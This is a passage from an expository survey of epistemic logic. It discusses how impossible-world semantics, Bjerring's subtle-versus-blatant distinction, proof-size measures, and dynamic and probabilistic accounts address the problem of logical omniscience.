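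Jago uses the same clauses to show how closure under known implication fails. Let p and q both be true and not false at a possible world w₁. At an impossible world w₂, let p be both true and false, and let q be neither. Both worlds are accessible. "If p then q", short for "not-p or q", is true at w₁ because q is true there, and at w₂ because p is false there, which makes not-p true. So the agent knows p and knows "if p then q", but she does not know q, because q is not true at w₂.

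The agent need not know any tautologies either. If there is an accessible world where no simple sentence is true or false, then no sentence built from simple sentences with "not", "and" and "or" is true there, including "p or not-p". Closure under equivalence also fails, since p is classically equivalent to "p and (q or not-q)", but the longer sentence is not true at a world where p is true and q is neither true nor false.

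The conjunction principle still holds, as most people would want, but so does the disjunction principle, which is less welcome. More generally, the agent's knowledge is closed under the weaker logic that these worlds obey. Under the clauses for "not", two negations cancel, so a person who believes p also believes p with a million negations in front. Jago imagines a sentence with more negation signs than there are electrons in the universe, which nobody could write down, let alone decide whether to believe. He adds that logicians have built mathematical theories on logics that tolerate contradictions, and no one knows all the consequences of those theories' axioms.

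Weakening the logic makes an agent omniscient about fewer things, but she remains a perfect reasoner in the weaker logic. Wansing warns that weakening the logic can also increase the amount of computation needed, although Levesque presented his system as more practical for computers than the standard one.

Even the failure of known implication is less helpful than it looks. Jago proves that an agent who knows A and knows "if A then B" must still know "B, or else both A and not-A". At every accessible world, A and "not-A or B" are true. If B is not true there, not-A must be, so A and not-A are both true. But almost anyone who knew that either B or a plain contradiction holds would conclude that B. On this model, then, an agent who doesn't know B has drawn a more complicated conclusion and missed an easier step. Adding an open world where only A and "if A then B" are true removes the problem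 but brings back the objection that the model is merely a list.

### The meaning of "not" and "and"

Another objection is that if "p and not-p" can be true at a world, "and" or "not" must mean something different there. Cresswell agreed. He wrote that reinterpreting the connectives so that a contradiction comes out true no more shows how a contradiction could be true "than calling birds 'pigs' shews us how pigs could fly". On his view, the connectives stand for different functions at different worlds, and nothing impossible happens at a nonclassical world.

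Jago argues that on this reading the worlds cannot explain ignorance. First-year logic students know the truth tables and can tell whether someone's use of "and" or "not" follows them. If impossible worlds differed from possible ones only in how people used these words, the students could rule out all of them and would know every tautology, which they do not. The reading also confuses what people say at a world with what is true of it. At a world where everyone calls birds "pigs", people can truly say "pigs fly", but the pigs there do not fly. Likewise, "p and not-p", in our sense of the words, correctly describes a world only if p both holds and fails to hold there. The worlds must therefore be genuinely impossible.

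In 1993, B. MacPherson used the charge of equivocation to argue against the whole impossible-worlds approach and offered a different logic of belief. Pietarinen (1998), in a reply also called *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, showed that MacPherson's own logic can be embedded in impossible-worlds semantics. This is awkward for MacPherson, but it does not show that the connectives keep their meaning, since both systems might equivocate. An earlier reply, *Avoiding omnidoxasticity in logics of belief* (1995), addressed the tendency of non-standard logics of belief to reintroduce the idealisation that troubles standard ones. It recommended starting from the fact that AI systems are finite and so cannot believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

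The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a more general form of the charge, W.V. Quine's claim that to change the logic is to change the subject. If Quine were right, an intuitionist who rejects "A or not-A" and a classical logician who accepts it would be talking past each other. Their dispute makes better sense if each understands the other's theory and thinks it necessarily false. A classical logician can reason about what would follow if intuitionism were correct. She will say that "A or not-A" would sometimes fail, but not that contradictions would stop entailing everything. Here she uses "or" and "not" in their usual senses to describe a situation she considers impossible.

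The same answer is available for open worlds. In the description of a world where "A and B" is true and A is not, "and" has its ordinary meaning, which is why the world is impossible. But then anyone who understands "and" can immediately see that no such world is possible, so it is hard to explain why they have not already ruled it out.

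## Which impossible worlds a competent reasoner can take seriously, 1997–2026

Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) proposes that every impossibility holds at some world, a principle Jago restates in his 2013 article *Impossible Worlds*. On this principle, there are worlds where "A and B" is true and A is not. One could instead model people who understand "and" by denying that such worlds exist.

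Nolan needed many worlds to explain conditionals about impossibilities. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become a werewolf" seems false, so there should be an impossible world where he squares the circle and remains human. Nolan's *Impossibility and Impossible Worlds* repeats an argument from 1997 that a theory admitting some impossibilities and not others is an awkward compromise. It is impossible for A and B both to be true while "A and B" is not, so there should be a world where that happens too. The same reasoning applies to every rule of inference, so, as with Rantala's open worlds, no logic holds in all of Nolan's worlds.

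Graham Priest called this the "American plan" and the view that all worlds obey some weaker logic the "Australasian plan". Nolan remarks that Priest seems to have switched from the Australasian plan to the American one.

Nolan's principle is about which worlds exist, while the omniscience problem is about which of them are accessible to a given person. Someone can accept the principle and still hold that a competent reasoner has ruled out the absurd worlds. But then we need a way to pick out a suitable class of worlds, since, as Bjerring insists, it is no use being told only that one exists among the rest.

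### Lewis's demand for a line

In a letter to Priest, published in 2004, David Lewis wrote that he had become convinced he could reason about impossible situations. But the ones he reasoned about were "subtly impossible", and he rejected any supposition that led to a blatant impossibility. Every use of impossible worlds seemed to him to require this distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities, "and that's just what I don't understand".

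Bjerring made the distinction precise for propositional logic. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains some sentence together with its negation, or if such a pair follows from it by one application of an inference rule. Any other inconsistent set is subtly inconsistent. The rules are the textbook ones, with two adjustments:

- From "A and B", one step gives both A and B.
- From ¬(A → B), one step gives both A and ¬B, since a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false.

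Bjerring uses one step but would accept two or some other small number. He counts steps of inference rather than symbols because a sentence like "Every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes" is short, yet neither it nor its negation is obviously false.

The competent reasoner in this account knows whatever she can infer in one step from what she already knows. If she knows "(A and B) and C", she also knows C, but she may not know A, which takes a second step. This rule must not apply to knowledge she gains by it, or she would know everything that follows in any number of steps. Bjerring prevents this by letting her state at a time cover a brief interval, long enough for one inference from the knowledge she started with.

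### Why a maximal world cannot be subtly impossible

A world is maximal if, for every sentence A, it makes at least one of A and not-A true. In *The Ontology of Impossible Worlds*, Vander Laan (1997) took impossible worlds to correspond to maximal inconsistent classes of propositions. Bjerring proved that any maximal world that violates propositional logic is blatantly impossible.

Suppose four sentences are true at some world: it is Monday (A); it is raining (B); if it is Monday, then if it is raining the match is off (A → (B → C)); and the match is not off (¬C). The set is inconsistent, but only subtly. One step of modus ponens gives B → C, and a second step gives C, which contradicts ¬C.

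If the world is maximal, however, it must also settle whether the match is off if it is raining:

- If B → C is true there, then B and B → C give C in one step, which contradicts ¬C.
- If ¬(B → C) is true there, then A and A → (B → C) give B → C in one step, which contradicts ¬(B → C).

Either way, the world is blatantly impossible. The general proof shows that any maximal world with no blatant inconsistency is a possible world. It defines "and" and "or" in terms of "not" and "if".

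1. For every A, exactly one of A and ¬A is true at w. At least one is true because w is maximal, and both together would be a blatant inconsistency.
2. If A → B and A are true at w, so is B. Otherwise ¬B would be true there, by step 1, and modus ponens would give a contradiction in one step.
3. If A → B is not true at w, then A is true there and B is not. By step 1, ¬(A → B) is true at w, and one step from it gives A and ¬B. If ¬A or B were true at w, there would be a contradiction.
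4. Steps 1 to 3 are the truth tables for "not" and "if". So if we give each simple sentence the truth value it has at w, the truth tables make every sentence true at w come out true. The sentences true at w are therefore consistent.

The proof works because a subtle contradiction is hard to find only when someone has to supply the lines between the premises and the contradiction. A maximal world already contains each of these lines or its negation. The first line whose negation it contains follows from the earlier lines in a single step, so the conflict is easy to find.

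Each of these worlds contains two or three sentences that a competent reasoner would reject as soon as she saw them together. She may be unable to find them among the infinitely many sentences in that world. A number theorist in 1980, for example, could not have located the conflict in a maximal world without Fermat's Last Theorem. But this difficulty does little to defend a theory on which accessible worlds are supposed to look possible.

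So the following three conditions on the stock of worlds cannot all hold:

1. There are impossible worlds.
2. There are no incomplete worlds, which make neither A nor not-A true for some A.
3. There are no blatantly impossible worlds.

Any two of them can hold together. Giving up the first brings back omniscience, and giving up the third brings back agents who may miss anything at all. Bjerring concludes that giving up the second is the most promising option, though he has doubts about that too.

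### What incomplete worlds cost

A world where only the four sentences about the match are true does not settle B → C, so it contains no blatant inconsistency, and a competent reasoner might take it seriously. But if this world is accessible to her, she does not know B → C, even if she knows both A and A → (B → C), from which it follows by a single step of modus ponens.

If we excluded every world that omits a one-step consequence of what is true there, knowledge would again be closed under the rules, however long the derivation. Each remaining world would contain the one-step consequences of its truths, the one-step consequences of those, and so on, including explicitly any contradiction that can be derived from them. Incomplete worlds therefore help only if a competent reasoner can sometimes miss an easy step.

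Philosophers have often wanted incomplete worlds for a different reason, which is that people have never thought about some subjects. Bjerring suggests handling this by leaving those subjects out of the language. His theorem still holds, because it applies to any language with "not" and "if", however few simple sentences the language starts with.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, handle unfamiliar subjects without impossible worlds. They adapt Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could wonder whether England would avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. In their logic, an agent is ignorant whether A if A is true in some of the possible worlds accessible to her and false in others, or if she does not grasp A's topic. The topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its simple parts. William III is therefore ignorant even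 of the tautology "England can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot".

This separates logically equivalent sentences but leaves the kind of omniscience that impossible worlds were meant to remove. It cannot model a student who knows the Peano axioms but not their consequences, because she grasps the topic of every theorem stated in the same vocabulary. On Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition, an agent who grasps the simple parts of a tautology is never ignorant of it, however long it is, because the tautology is true at all her accessible worlds.

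### Jago's vague boundary

*The Impossible* (Jago, 2014) and *Impossible Worlds* (Francesco Berto and Jago, 2019) accept incomplete worlds, but exclude a world as a serious candidate if a short proof leads from what it represents to a contradiction. They judge how short a proof is by its size. Modus ponens has size 3, and disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not-A" to B) has size 4.

Counting the stages of a proof gives these values. The proof starts by supposing that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and it splits wherever a sentence could be true in two ways:

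| Stage | Modus ponens | Disjunctive syllogism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A and A → B are true, B is false | "A or B" and not-A are true, B is false |
| 2 | First way for A → B to be true: A is false. Contradiction | Since not-A is true, A is false |
| 3 | Second way: B is true. Contradiction | First way for "A or B" to be true: A is true. Contradiction |
| 4 | | Second way: B is true. Contradiction |

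By the same count, the inference about the match, from A, B and A → (B → C) to C, has size 5. It would take an enormous proof to show that a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false is impossible, so that world remains among those a competent reasoner can take seriously.

There is no exact size at which proofs stop being short, and Jago uses this vagueness to deal with the missed easy steps. A woman may know p₁ and each of a thousand conditionals, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, but not know p₁₀₀₁. Some sentence in the chain must then be the first she does not know. It follows by one modus ponens from two things she does know, so she has missed a trivial consequence.

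Jago accepts this conclusion. He denies that it is determinately true of any particular step that she missed it, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. In his models, it is vague which worlds are accessible. He adds that we may assert only what is determinately true, so we can never properly say of a given trivial consequence that someone has failed to know it. This would explain why "she knows that A and that if A then B, but she doesn't know that B" sounds wrong even to people who are sure that nobody is omniscient.

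This is persuasive for long chains of inference, but less so for ordinary lapses. A man who knows that it is Monday, and that the museum is closed if it is Monday, may still set off for the museum, and it seems clear which consequence he has missed. Jago could say that one premise had slipped the man's mind, so he did not determinately know both when he left the house. That may be right, but it looks much like Stalnaker's second explanation, on which people keep their information in separate fragments.

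Obvious logical truths raise a different problem. A world where "A or not-A" is false is easy to exclude because the proof takes only three steps. A world where "A or not-A" is neither true nor false provides no premise for such a proof. If such a world is accessible to someone, she does not believe "A or not-A". Bjerring thinks that even minimally rational agents accept truths like this, so some worlds are too incomplete to describe anything these agents would take seriously. He asks how we can identify those worlds.

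One could require every accessible world to make the obvious tautologies true. This avoids logical omniscience only if knowledge is not closed under modus ponens. If it were closed, an agent who knew the axioms of propositional logic would know every tautology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic worry, that it is unclear how well the length of a proof matches how obvious something is. One of Bjerring's own examples supports this. He calls "not-A, and A, and A, and A …", nested to the right, a blatant contradiction despite its length, but it is subtle by his one-step definition, because the first step yields only not-A and a shorter conjunction. If we put fifty unrelated sentences between not-A and A, the contradiction takes about fifty steps to extract, though a reader can find it by scanning the line.

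The mismatch can be far larger. Everybody sees that if eleven letters go into ten pigeonholes, two of them must share. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, a standard proof system for propositional logic, the shortest proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeonholes. A measure based on proofs in such a system would count the denial of the principle as very subtle. A stronger system would shorten these proofs, but the boundary would then depend on which system we chose, and we would need some reason to think that people use that one.

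### Competence as what an agent can work out

Bjerring came back to the problem with Mattias Skipper in *A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019). They developed an approach that Skipper, writing as Mattias Skipper Rasmussen, had set out in *Dynamic epistemic logic and logical omniscience* (2015). On their view, it was a mistake to look for logical competence in what a person believes at a single moment. It shows in what she can infer from what she believes. Their central principle is roughly this:

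> If B follows from an agent's beliefs in n steps, then there are n steps of reasoning after which she believes B.

In the match example, suppose that two worlds are accessible to the agent. At the first, only A, B and A → (B → C) are true. At the second, ¬C is also true. She believes the three shared sentences but not C. Her first step of reasoning adds B → C to both worlds, and her second adds C. The second world now contains both C and ¬C, so she discards it. C is true at the remaining world, so she now believes it.

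An agent who can make easy inferences is no longer thereby omniscient. Two one-step inferences make up a two-step inference, and she could believe a theorem a million steps away after a million steps. Blatantly impossible worlds also don't need to be excluded at the outset, since she can rule them out by reasoning. Similarly, Halpern and Pucella's Alice excludes more worlds as she computes more.

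But a person who can reach a belief may never form it. Under the principle, some sequence of n steps leads to B, but many other sequences from the same beliefs lead elsewhere. The principle holds both for a person who draws obvious conclusions without effort and for one who could draw them but never does. The second person may believe "A and B" without believing A, the combination that made people doubt whether such an agent understands "and".

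Bjerring and Skipper can answer that competence is an ability, and that people have abilities they are not using. This seems right about theorems, which people have to work out. It is less convincing about the step from "A and B" to A, where we expect people to believe A, not merely to be able to infer it. To explain why they believe it, a defender of the account would have to add that people take certain steps automatically, and specify which steps and how many in a row.

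### Degrees of belief in logical truths

Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea to degrees of belief. Halpern and Pucella had shown that a tautology can have a probability below 1 when impossible worlds carry weight. Pettigrew asks when it is rational to have such degrees of belief and how they should change as a person learns some logic. He builds on a 1967 paper in which Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person, given the reasoning she has done so far.

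Standard Bayesian theory requires a person's degrees of belief to be a weighted average of the truth values at logically possible worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Pettigrew instead averages over the worlds the person has not yet ruled out. The usual argument from accuracy still applies. If her degrees of belief are not such an average, other degrees of belief would be closer to the truth at every world she still takes seriously.

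Suppose someone is certain of A, B and A → (B → C), has not thought about how they fit together, and gives a quarter of the weight to a world where C is false. Her degree of belief in C is then ¾, but the standard theory requires it to be 1. Once she works out that C follows, she drops that world and her degree of belief rises to 1. Pettigrew also gives an account of when logical ignorance is irrational, and he still requires omniscience of ideal agents, who have no limits on computation or memory.

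Bjerring's theorem does not rule out the impossible world in this example if the reasoner has no opinion about B → C, because her worlds need only settle the sentences she has opinions about. If she starts to consider B → C, that the match is off if it is raining, each of her worlds must settle it too, and every world where C is false is then one inference away from a contradiction. Finding a proof may mostly be a matter of thinking of the right intermediate sentence to consider.
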